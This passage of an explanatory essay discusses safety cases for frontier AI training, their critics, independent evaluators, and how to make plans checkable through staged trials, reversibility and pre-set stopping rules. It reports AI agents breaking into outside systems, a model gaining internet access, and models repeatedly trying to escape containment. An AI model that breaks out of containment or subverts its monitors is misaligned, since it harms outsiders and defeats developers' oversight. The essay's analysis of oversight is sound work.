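The safety case is the most direct borrowing from engineering. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines it as a report that argues, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for the context where people will use it. Aviation and nuclear power already use such reports, and the paper proposes that AI developers should too. The context matters as much as it does for a medical device. A model that is safe enough in a sealed computer cluster may not be safe enough with access to people's email.

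A safety case starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones, each with its own evidence. For a training run, the main claim might be that the model will do no serious harm outside the laboratory. One supporting claim could be that the model can't reach the internet, and another could be that staff will notice any attempt in time to stop it. A critic can challenge each claim separately, and can also ask whether the supporting claims together are enough to establish the main one.

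In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and an automatic or human grader rewards good results. OpenAI described full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

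*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by Bu on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. After the training team writes its safety case, another team member writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody answers a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. If somebody finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI must be ready to pause every run that depends on that case.

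These rules address weaknesses in engineering practice. NASA only recommends that engineers report dissenting opinions, and Boeing did not revisit its reasoning about the MD-11's engine mount after mechanics found a cracked lug in 2007. But the rules all concern how people handle evidence, and they can't supply evidence that doesn't exist. An aircraft's safety case draws on tests that load wings until they break and on millions of flights in similar aircraft.

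The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls OpenAI's list a good one to aim for and says that fully carrying it out would be far better than current practice. But he worries that it lists risks one by one, and doesn't think the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. This is MIRI's objection applied to a particular document. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), which comes from safety assurance, also finds significant limitations in the safety cases that alignment researchers have written.

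The criticism is stronger for some claims than for others. Whether a model can reach the internet depends on software and cables, and engineers can test it by attacking the system. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, reports that teams of the company's strongest models keep trying to break out. OpenAI had paused frontier AI training after a model briefly gained internet access, and resumed it without that access on 1 October. Three weeks later, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system (Singh, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). A fault that an attacker can demonstrate is good evidence, but finding several doesn't show how many remain.

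Whether the model would try to break out is much harder to establish, because it depends on behaviour in situations that nobody has listed. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training because it can't yet fully rely on the model's alignment. Releasing the model to the public means loosening that isolation, so safety then depends more on how the model behaves. Evidence about that behaviour is the weakest part of the safety case, yet it matters most when the most people are exposed. OpenAI's September guidelines cover only the training stage.

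Checks on OpenAI's models have become more independent, but not fully so. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine claims such as that training did not encourage the models to subvert their developers, and that monitors would detect any reasoning about doing so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to leave out confidential information, but not to leave out a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. OpenAI's own leaders also hold the vetoes over a training run, whereas an aircraft maker needs the FAA's approval before it can sell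 an airliner.

### Redesigning a plan so that it can be checked

Chip designers added scan chains so that testers could read a chip's internal state. A planner can similarly design a plan with checking in mind, by introducing it in stages, keeping it reversible and deciding in advance what to monitor.

Stages help when the early ones are likely to expose a flaw. Suppose a sound reform would bring benefits of £2 billion a year for ten years, but there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden flaw that would cost £100 billion (invented numbers). Introducing it everywhere at once has an expected gain of

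0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = £8 billion.

If the reform is sound, a year's trial in a tenth of the country means losing £1.8 billion of benefits. If the reform is flawed and the trial reveals it, the loss is limited to £10 billion. The expected gain rises to about £13.6 billion if the trial has an 80 per cent chance of revealing the flaw, but falls to £6.4 billion if it has no chance of doing so. In this example, the trial is worth the delay if the chance of revealing the flaw is above 18 per cent.

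The pilot with 500 scattered tenants would probably be below that, because it can't show what happens to rents. Paying every tenant in a few whole cities would be a better test, since landlords there would face nearly the same conditions as under the national scheme. This trial would cost more and would still miss some effects, because landlords might wait until it was over to raise rents. The government could discourage waiting by not announcing the trial's end date, but that would make it harder for tenants to plan.

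Plans that look reversible often can't be fully undone. A parliament can repeal the subsidy in a day, but landlords will still have the mortgages they took out because of it. A regulator can withdraw a drug but can't undo the injuries it has caused. Returning to an earlier version of an AI model is useful if the fault is in the model, but it doesn't help outsiders whose computers the model has already entered. By October 2026 OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

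Monitoring requires someone to decide in advance which reading is a reason to stop, which OceanGate failed to do for the Titan's changed hull. Officials could commit to suspending the subsidy if rents in the trial cities rise 3 per cent more than in similar cities elsewhere. OpenAI's automatic pause is a similar rule. Such rules are more reliable than an alarm that depends on someone being willing to halt an expensive project.

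Plans can also be written in a way that makes them easier to check. Ma proposes that researchers publish a "blueprint" alongside each paper, a diagram that links every claim to its evidence and assumptions. The author does the extra work once, and each later checker can examine one small argument instead of reconstructing all of them from the text. If a blueprint took 20 hours to write and saved each of ten checkers five hours, it would save 30 hours overall. An AI system could be required to supply one with every plan. But if the plan leaves out a requirement, the diagram can leave it out too. Ma also notes that formal proof isn't available outside mathematics, so a blueprint is only meant to make inspection easier.

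Meeting these conditions takes time and reduces performance. OpenAI admits that its new requirements slow down releases. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that in August the company had already paused many of its projects until they met stricter security rules. Performance suffers because a model that trains without the internet can't practise on live websites, and a reform that has to be reversible can't include a railway. Accepting only plans that people can check therefore means rejecting some that would have worked better. Delay can also be deadly, for example when the plan is a vaccine during an epidemic. A competitor who skips the checks avoids these drawbacks until something goes wrong, and other people may then suffer most of the harm.
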